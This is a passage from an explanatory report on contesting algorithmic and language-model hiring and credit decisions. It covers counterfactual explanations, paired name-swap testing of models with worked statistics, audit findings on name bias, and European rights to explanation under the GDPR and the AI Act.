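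Counterfactuals are much better evidence of discrimination than of its absence. Wachter and colleagues explain that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision about that person depended on race, though this does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. If it changes only the person's income, race may also have mattered, because each counterfactual describes only some of what the decision depended on.

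Ruling out discrimination would require many tests. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes an applicant who would still have been rejected if she had been white, and also if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. Finding this requires testing combinations of characteristics, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Three characteristics give 7 combinations and five give 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

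### Adapting the person or correcting the decision

The payroll certificate changes the applicant, while rescoring her CV without the bias would change the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain this difference using a refused loan. Recourse in the computer scientists' sense assumes that the bank was right and the borrower would not have repaid. Good advice then helps her both get the loan and repay it. Contesting starts from the possibility that the bank was wrong and she would have repaid, in which case only the decision needs to change.

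Adapting also means accepting the goal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that recourse usually begins after someone has set the goal, such as employment or credit. Advice on how to reach a score of 78 does not show whether the score measures anything relevant to payroll work.

Huang and Grote argue that the two kinds of recourse need different information, because advice for next time concerns things a person can change and a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she can't. In their example, Kenji is rejected for a job he would have got with one more year of experience, which the software reports as the smallest change. He would also have got the job if he had been white. They argue that he may demand a review on that basis, even if the software ranks being white as a larger change and race was not the main reason for his rejection.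 The company has an incentive to tell him only about the experience.

Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical about counterfactuals. If a nearly identical applicant would have got the opposite decision, that suggests an error somewhere, but the error might be in the other applicant's favour. Sometimes there is no error at all, as when a bank lends to someone aged 18 and refuses someone aged 17. They think three other kinds of evidence give stronger grounds for reversing a decision:

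- Equally good models disagree about the person.
- The decision relied on incorrect information, and correcting it would change the result.
- The person has further evidence that outweighs what the model considered.

The payroll applicant might show, for example, that the software misread her dates, or that she ran a charity's payroll during the eighteen months. To challenge the dates, she would need to see what the company recorded and test whether correcting it changes the result.

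This scepticism applies less to direct discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards, so they ask whether the bank predicted repayment correctly. Kenji's complaint doesn't depend on whether he would have been good at the job. If the counterfactual changes a feature that the company may not use, it is evidence of the wrong itself. The sceptics have a stronger case on indirect discrimination. If the payroll applicant learns that she would have got an interview without the gap, she knows which criterion to challenge, but not whether the company can justify it.

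Both papers recommend letting people test a limited number of altered inputs of their choice. The company would then no longer control which counterfactuals an applicant sees. She could submit her CV under a man's name, with the gap filled in, or with both changes. But using queries to look for discrimination would leave her fewer for learning how to improve her next application.

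## Testing for discrimination without knowing the reasons

If the payroll applicant can resubmit her CV under a man's name, she can look for discrimination without anyone explaining the first decision. She could hardly do this with a human recruiter, who might remember the first CV and guess what she was doing. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that this difference should make discrimination easier to prove when an algorithm was involved, though they accept that nobody can work out what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code. An investigator with access can change one feature of an applicant, run the algorithm again and see whether the decision changes, whereas people may lie about their reasons or not know them.

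They attach the condition that companies must store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Their argument was about systems that an organisation trains for a particular purpose, such as predicting which salespeople will bring in the most revenue. An investigator can ask whether revenue was a fair thing to predict and whether the records were biased. The logistics company made no such choices, because it rents a general-purpose model that nobody trained to predict who would be good at payroll. Investigators therefore have less to learn from how the model was built, but changing the name and running the model again still works as well.

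### How a paired test works

The method comes from experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* recounts the best-known one, in which researchers sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A paired test of a language model applies the same idea in five steps:

1. The tester takes the prompt and the CV exactly as the tool sent them to the model.
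2. She makes a copy and changes only the name, along with any title or pronoun that would contradict it.
3. She runs both versions many times, in separate sessions, with the same model and settings.
4. She counts the decisions and calculates whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. She repeats this with other names and other CVs to find out whether the pattern is general.

Large studies often run many CVs once under each name. Pairs that get the same decision under both names reveal nothing about the direction of a bias, so the usual calculation, McNemar's test, ignores them. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* pairs favour the other, the test statistic is

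χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran 24,024 pairs on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, which gives a value of about 186. The bias is beyond doubt, yet 94% of the pairs got the same decision under both names.

Noise is easy to mistake for bias in such tests. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe an error in their earlier draft. They had given models the same profile under six names, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and compared it with the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial disparity. But the range of six random scores is, on average, wider than the range of two. If the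 names had no effect and the noise were normally distributed, the ratio would still average about 2.25.

### What recent tests have found

GPT-3.5 preferred white names, but none of the 13 later models in the same audit significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Of the 12 later models tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

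Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less evidence of discrimination. They sent 40,726 requests containing job applications, loan applications or descriptions of emergency patients to five models current in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The models shortlisted about 56% of job applications, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, which chance could explain. To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial biases to the patient results. The method reliably detected the larger biases but not the smallest, so the study could have missed small biases in the models.

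Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from repeated runs of four models and found that names had a small effect in hiring. White men's names got the lowest scores wherever the effect was significant, but the effect was at most about a third of the typical variation between identical runs.

This evidence suggests that few current models would refuse women interviews because of their names. A white man might have better grounds for suspicion, and discrimination law protects him too. But the averages cannot rule out a bias against the payroll applicant's particular CV, and all these tests used short, plain prompts.

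Karvonen and Marks found that models that seem unbiased with simple prompts can become biased when the prompt describes a real company. With a description of Meta in the prompt, three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. These models are older than the ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but finding no bias with a simple prompt is still weak evidence that a vendor's tool is unbiased.

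The mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. Llama-3.1-8B refused the application from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions of an application, it gave more reasons for refusing the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations. Counting only approvals would miss this difference, which would leave the minority applicant with a longer list of problems to fix.

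Housing organisations have long sent pairs of testers to estate agents to see whether the agents steer them to different areas. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to test seven older models, including GPT-4o, by asking them to recommend postcodes to homebuyers in four US cities. When the prompt gave the buyer's race and no housing preferences, in every city at least one model steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered white buyers towards whiter areas. Results varied between cities, and adding preferences such as a short commute often increased the number of models that steered. The study shows how models respond when a prompt states race, but a landlord's or lender's prompt might never do so.

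### Two hundred runs of one CV

Suppose the logistics company's tool prompts the model for a yes or no on whether to interview an applicant, instead of a score. The payroll applicant's expert runs her CV 100 times under her own name and 100 times under a man's. The model outputs yes 48 times with her name and 62 times with the man's.

The difference is 14 percentage points. If the name had no effect, both sets of runs would share one underlying rate, and the best estimate of it would be 110 out of 200, or 0.55. The expert divides the observed difference by the amount of variation expected from chance:

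*z* = (0.62 − 0.48) ÷ √[0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.99

A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the name had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about 4.7% of such tests.

The result only just passes, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 28 points. The result would mean very little if the expert had tried twenty men's names and reported the one with the largest gap, because one in twenty should pass by chance. She can remove most of this doubt by running each version 1,000 times. If the rates stayed the same, *z* would rise to 6.3 and the interval would narrow to between 10 and 18 points. The computing costs should be low, since Morla and colleagues' whole benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model.

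So far she has compared only two names. She would need to test several women's and several men's names to attribute the difference to sex, and repeat the test with other CVs to show that the tool is biased against women in general.

### Whether the name cost her the interview

Even 2,000 runs would not prove that the applicant lost this interview because of her name. The model also rejected her CV in 38% of the runs under the man's name, so it might have rejected her real application under that name too.

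Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the quantity she needs, which they call the probability of necessity. In her case, it is the probability that she would have got the interview under the other name, given that she was rejected under her own. Her rejection rate was 0.52 and the rate under the man's name was 0.38, so the probability is at least

(0.52 − 0.38) ÷ 0.52 ≈ 27%

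To see where this comes from, imagine 100 occasions on which the model might have judged her, and suppose we could know its answer under both names each time. It would reject her on 52 of them. If her own name never helped her, the 38 rejections under the man's name would all fall within those 52, and the name would account for the other 14. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Without it, 27% is only a lower bound, because her name might get her an interview on some occasions and lose her one on others. The totals of 48 and 62 would look the same:

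| Occasions when only her own name gets the interview | Occasions when only the man's name does | Share of her 52 rejections due to her name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 27% |
| 10 | 24 | 46% |
| 38 | 52 | 100% |

The expert cannot tell which row is true, because each of her runs shows the answer under only one name. But changing the name can favour the Black name for some applicants and the white name for others. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two names different decisions in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs. It favoured Black names overall, but favoured the white name in about 40% of those 3,643 pairs.

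More runs would make the bias more certain but would not help prove her own case. If the true rejection rates are 52% and 38%, the lower bound will stay at 27% however often the expert runs the CV. It exceeds one half only when the CV is rejected more than twice as often under her name as under the other. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used this doubling as the threshold for deciding responsibility. A company could therefore use a model that demonstrably harms women's chances, even though no individual woman could show that it probably harmed her.

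A detailed log might show whether her name caused the rejection. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if it falls below the model's probability of yes, which is 0.48 under her name and 0.62 under the man's. If the log shows a draw of 0.55, the man's name would have got her the interview. If it shows 0.80, she would have been rejected under either name. Her own name can never help her under this procedure, so monotonicity holds, and 27% is the exact probability, for someone who does not know the draw, that the man's name would have reversed her rejection. The answer is less clear if the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. When the application is replayed with the man's name and the same random numbers, the reasoning may change by a word. Later random numbers then apply to different sentences, and the result may depend on arbitrary details of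 the software.

If the company runs the model at temperature zero, a single pair might be enough. But outputs can vary even then, so the expert should repeat the runs before concluding that the name caused the difference.

### What the expert needs to rerun a decision

Although a paired test needs no insight into the weights, it does need other things, and the applicant controls almost none of them:

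| What the expert needs | Who controls it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, and the CV as the software read it | Deployer and vendor | She tests a different task |
| The exact model version | Vendor and AI developer | She may test a successor with different biases |
| The temperature and other settings | Vendor, within limits the developer sets | The rates of yes and no may shift |
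| The record of the random draw | Whoever runs the model, if they kept it | She can measure the applicant's chances but cannot replay her result |
| The other applicants' scores | Deployer and vendor | She cannot tell whether a higher score would have meant an interview |
| Permission to submit hundreds of altered CVs | Vendor and AI developer | She cannot run the test at all |

She may have to fight for each item. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) observe in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that trade secrets are even harder to get from a supplier that is not a party to the lawsuit. But a paired test allows a compromise in which the vendor keeps its prompt confidential, runs the expert's altered CVs itself under her supervision, and returns only the decisions.

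If the vendor refuses, the expert can rent the same model and write her own prompt. This might reveal a strong bias, but Karvonen and Marks's results show how much adding one description of the employer can change the gap, so the company could reasonably reply that she had not tested its tool.

A person harmed by a model may also run out of time to test it. Once a developer withdraws a model that it offers only over the internet, outsiders can no longer run it. Testing its successor is a poor substitute, because bias can change from one model to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap between men and women in that study, 5.8 points in favour of women. A man who suspected that he had lost an interview because of this model could no longer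 test it on Anthropic's own service.

Evidence can survive a model's withdrawal. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it, and a developer that still has the weights of a withdrawn model could run the test for a court. Stored scores of past applicants may also reveal differences between groups, though they cannot show what one applicant would have scored under another name. It is safest to run the test early, before anyone knows whether there will be a lawsuit.

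### What changing the name leaves out

A name is an imperfect signal of race because it also suggests other things, such as social class. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their test, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred followed the same pattern. A difference in how a model treats the names could therefore be a response to race or class. The signal can also be too weak. Keita and colleagues tested whether four models could identify the ethnic group each CV was meant to suggest, using names and other clues such as memberships and languages. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly, but identified only 8% of the white ones as white, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

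Changing the name also leaves every other clue in place. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, separate the direct effect of a protected characteristic from effects that pass through something else. The expert's 14 points estimate the direct effect of the name:

P(interview | man's name, her career) − P(interview | her name, her career)

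But if the applicant took eighteen months off to look after a baby, her sex may also have affected the decision through the gap in her CV. Both versions of the CV contain that gap, so the test cannot detect this effect. Estimating it would require a judgement about what her career would have looked like if she were a man, and rerunning the model cannot provide that judgement.

Clues to ethnicity can also survive when names are removed. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 CVs without names and with English as the only language, varying only the description of community work and interests. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. When the models scored the CVs for a job, the clues moved the scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can recognise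 someone's background does not necessarily score them lower for it, so the expert has to test the effect on scores separately, by changing the clues as well as the name.

The way a person writes is harder to change than a name, and a rental applicant's message would carry the same dialect under any name. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) gave ten open-weight models sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer as a prospective tenant. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English in every model. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English in this setting, so the models were not simply penalising anything that seemed Nigerian. The study measured associations, not decisions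 about tenancies.

The format of a test can create or hide a bias. Chen and Xiao also had models compare CVs in pairs. When the models had to choose a winner, one group's selection rate appeared to be only 39% of the rate for Anglo candidates. When the researchers allowed ties, most models called nearly every pair a tie and the disparity vanished. Showing a model several copies of one CV under different names can also reveal the test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such requests were for, and 89% of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. The payroll applicant's expert avoids both problems by submitting one CV at a time in the tool's own prompt, so nothing reveals the comparison.

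Finally, a person may have influenced the outcome. Binkyte and colleagues propose asking whether the decision would have been different if the company had not used an algorithm, and comparing the effect of sex on the model's decisions with its effect on the company's earlier human decisions. A model might treat women worse than men but still treat them better than the recruiters it replaced did. That comparison would help judge the company's choice to use the model, but would not excuse how the model treated the applicant.

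Nobody opened the payroll applicant's application, number 74, so there was no human override to find. If a recruiter had read her CV and rejected her himself, the expert's runs would test only the recommendation he saw. She would also need to know how often he departed from such recommendations, and for which applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that proper records would show every case in which a human overrode the algorithm.

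## The European right to an explanation

So far the payroll applicant has depended on the company's goodwill for everything her expert needs. In the European Union she also has a legal right to demand information. This right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data is the controller.

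Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to find out whether such decision-making took place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

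In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), said that the main purpose of giving people information about a decision is to let them contest it, and that the right to contest would not fully protect them if they could not first understand the reasons. The court did not hold that contesting a decision is impossible without the reasons. Without them, the payroll applicant could still insist that a person read her application, but she would have to guess which points to address.

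Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The lorry driver could try to use this rule, though she would have to argue that a name suggesting her ethnic origin counts as data about that origin. The payroll applicant could not use it if the model had scored her lower because she was a woman.

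### When a score counts as a decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated probabilities and left the decisions to lenders. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains that these probabilities predict people's capacity to pay when they apply for credit. A woman whom a lender had turned down objected that she still could not follow how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. The data protection authority in Hesse refused to intervene because it considered SCHUFA's answers sufficient, according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

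In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A different ruling would have left a gap in the law, because a lender usually cannot explain a score it did not calculate. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes the court as refusing to let the formal division of labour decide the matter. IHK Saarland reports that the German court that referred the case then concluded that the woman could demand meaningful information from SCHUFA.

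Under the same test, Article 22 could apply to the logistics company's tool, because the score alone kept the recruiter from seeing application number 74. If the recruiter had read all 240 applications and treated the scores as one factor among several, Article 22 would probably not apply. Who owes the explanation depends on the arrangement between the employer and the vendor. If the vendor runs the tool only on the employer's instructions, the employer remains the controller. A vendor that scores people for its own purposes, as a credit agency does, may be a controller itself.

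Someone outside the company will find it hard to prove which of these things happened, and German courts disagree about how much she must prove. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court ruling, presumes, subject to rebuttal, that a score was decisive if the recipient paid for it. Two higher courts were stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that the possibility of influence is not enough. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) requires the claimant to show concretely that a decision about her rested at least largely on the score.

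The dispute has also reached Austria's supreme administrative court, where an appellant asked whether the right to information requires a concrete decision, or whether it is enough that the appellant might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The Bayreuth approach seems fairer to people who were refused, because only the two companies know how they used the score.

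### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the CJEU calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything further. In October 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR.

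CK won the case but received nothing. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city answered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had sent her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
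- the mathematical formula
- the value that she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

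The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The word "actually" makes this requirement the legal counterpart of faithfulness, since even a clear account of some other calculation would not meet it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the real assessment and why that assessment differed from the result it had shown her.

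The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Sending CK a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse a controller from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

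Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that this blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list.

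The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not require this. It held that she may check the accuracy of her own data under another part of Article 15, and it left the authority or the court to assess information that the company claims is protected. She may therefore have to rely on an official or a judge to find out whether the explanation is true.

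### What a company that uses a language model could send

The ruling concerned a credit score, so how it applies to a language model is a matter of argument. The logistics company could send the payroll applicant several things:

| What the company could send | What the applicant would learn | Whether it would meet the CJEU's standard |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, or a printout of the calculation | Nothing she could follow | No, because even a much shorter formula would not be enough |
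| The model's two-sentence rationale | A plausible reason for the score | Not without evidence that it describes what produced the score |
| The prompt and the rule that the recruiter opens the top twenty | How the company organised the selection | In part, because it leaves out how her data led to 61 |
| Average scores from many runs with altered CVs | Which changes would have raised her score | Probably, if the company chose the changes honestly |

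The CJEU requires controllers to tell people which of their personal data they used, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should understand how the data were used. The company could accurately tell the applicant that it used every word of her CV, but that would not help her. To explain how it used the CV, the company might cite the criteria in its prompt as the principles it applied, but those criteria may not have decided her score.

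That leaves testing the model with altered CVs as the most promising way to comply. In *Explaining credit scores*, a commentary on the ruling, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) note that counterfactual methods like this work for any type of model and usually reveal too little for anyone to reconstruct it. The fact that nobody can interpret a language model therefore does not by itself prevent a company from giving the kind of explanation the CJEU was willing to accept.

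Langenbucher and Bauer recognise that a company could pick the counterfactuals that suit it, as with the payroll certificate. They therefore want a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, to inspect models directly and produce standard explanations on request.

They also criticise the CJEU for denying people the formula, which experts could have translated for them. This reads slightly too much into the ruling, which held that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. An authority or court can still order a company to disclose more. With a language model, permission to submit altered CVs would help the applicant's expert more than the formula would.

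A bigger obstacle for an honest company could be that the vendor has replaced the model since the recruitment round. The company could prepare for this by testing a few standard variants of each CV during the round and keeping the results. If it did not, losing the model would be a poor excuse, since the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

### What follows when nobody can explain

A controller that cannot explain its decision breaches the GDPR, and authorities have begun to act on this. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately answering customers who asked why an automated system had refused them credit cards despite their good credit. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

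Courts can also order the explanation itself. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports a separate case in which a credit agency denied making automated decisions and claimed trade secrecy, but did not submit the supposed secrets to the court despite repeated requests. Scores that the agency had passed to other companies came to light only during the proceedings. In May 2025, almost six and a half years after the complaint was filed in December 2018, Austria's Federal Administrative Court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

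Another Austrian case shows that someone can win without knowing the reasons for a decision. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically rejected a customer because of an automated score from the credit agency KSV1870. After he complained, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, ruled in September 2025 that the score was unlawful. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* explains that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, because KSV1870 had no contract with him, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. The authority prohibited the agency from using his data for such scores without his consent. It also ordered an explanation, but the finding of unlawfulness did not depend on one.

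The authority accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for a lack of transparency. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented the customer, expected both companies to appeal.

None of this amounts to a finding of discrimination. If the payroll applicant showed that a machine alone had rejected her and that no exception applied, an authority could declare the decision unlawful without anyone explaining her score of 61. If an exception did apply, she could still demand that a person reconsider her application. But the vacancy would probably be gone by then, and a fine would not go to her. She could claim compensation under the GDPR if she showed that the breach caused her some damage. The company could avoid most of these duties next time by having a recruiter give every application genuine consideration,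 whether or not he saw the score.

### Proposed changes to Article 22 and the British reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. An employer with hundreds of applicants could then rely on the contract exception more easily. The proposal is part of a wider package of GDPR changes. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) notes that the package goes well beyond technical adjustments and predicts at least two to three years of negotiations.

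The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes it by replacing the general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Under these safeguards, the person must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which would probably include a decision on an application that nobody opened. The CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet came after Brexit, so British courts may consider them but need not follow them.

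### A weaker right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation, which applies even if a human made the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). A person has this right if a deployer based a decision about her on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination. She does not have to prove the harm first. Annex III includes systems that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or determine eligibility for public benefits, but does not mention private landlords' screening of tenants.

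The deployer must give the applicant a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". The logistics company could explain the role by saying that the tool scored and ranked all 240 applications and that the recruiter opened the first twenty. The main elements might be her rank of 74 and the company's decision to interview six people from the top of the list. A company could give this explanation even if the model were completely opaque, because none of it concerns how the model arrived at her score of 61.

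This is reasonable when a recruiter weighs a score against other considerations, since he can explain how he interpreted it, but less so when the score decided the outcome. The applicant could then argue that a letter giving only "your score was too low" as the reason is not meaningful, because the basis for the score was the main element of the decision. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so if a machine alone rejected her, she would rely on the GDPR, which sets a stricter standard.

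A Bulgarian court has asked the CJEU how much Article 86 requires. EU Law Radar reports that the case is a dispute between two insurers in which a court-appointed expert used software to help prepare his report. One question is whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm behind every calculation. EU Law Radar comments that requiring this would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, but that otherwise the software licence would determine how much anyone can explain. It expects the CJEU to choose a position in between.

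The same Bulgarian court had earlier referred to the CJEU a telecoms company's claim against a customer who disputed his automatically calculated bills (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). Its questions include whether a judge may demand the source code and "black box data" (CJEU, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). That would go far beyond the explanation Article 86 provides for, which covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and phone billing does not appear in Annex III. The CJEU rejected the Bulgarian court's second reference in the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). In May 2026, Smith predicted in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither the insurance case nor the first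 billing case could yet succeed under Article 86.

### Whether Article 86 already has effect

Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do. They will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

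Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act as a whole began to apply in August 2026, though it does not discuss Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, likewise says the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. On this reading, the payroll applicant has had the right since August. The reasons for the delay also have little to do with Article 86, since a company needs no technical standard to describe how it used a score.

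There are two arguments against this reading. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk has been postponed. The second is that the postponed rules also exempt some of the listed systems. Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and the list is already public, but until the exemptions apply, it is unclear exactly which systems the article covers.

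The amended Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. The exemption includes deployers and covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. Read literally, it means that a company using a hiring tool today would have to comply with Article 86 only if the tool's design changed significantly after the rules began to apply in December 2027. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as such a change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest, so a person refused benefits might have to wait until then for a right to an explanation.

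The preamble to the amendment gives some reason to read this exemption more narrowly. It discusses the exemption only in relation to providers, certification and the requirements for selling a system, and never suggests that people should lose their right to an explanation from a deployer. But the wording of Article 111(2) is broad, and a cautious lawyer would not rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027. The applicant still loses nothing by citing Article 86 alongside the GDPR in the same letter.

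### Rights for people who already suspect something

Both rights run into the Catch-22 Chesterman describes, since people must already suspect something before they ask. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR partly address this by requiring controllers to tell people about solely automated decisions, and the logic behind them, without waiting for a request. Companies do not always comply. According to noyb, neither the energy supplier nor KSV1870 had told the customer about the automated check. In the case PPC Land reports, the Austrian credit agency had denied making automated decisions even when asked.

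Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, but this duty has been postponed until December 2027. If Article 86 already applies, an applicant may be entitled to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision before the Act requires anyone to tell her that one was used.

She could know about the system and still not suspect discrimination, because the GDPR's right of access covers her own data, not the other 239 scores. She could ask an authority or a court to examine those scores, but she would first need a reason for them to do so.

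Public bodies are better placed to investigate a whole group of applicants. Under the amended AI Act, authorities that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain companies' compliance documentation through the market surveillance authorities that supervise AI systems. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that several member states have not yet appointed their supervisory authorities, and companies will not have to produce most of the documentation for hiring tools until December 2027. The amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

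## American duties to state reasons for refusing credit or work

The United States has no general counterpart to the European right to an explanation. Federal law requires reasons for a refusal only in some sectors, so what applicants can find out depends on what they applied for. A bank that turns down a loan application must say why, but an employer that rejects a job applicant usually doesn't have to, although a few states are beginning to change this.

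### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

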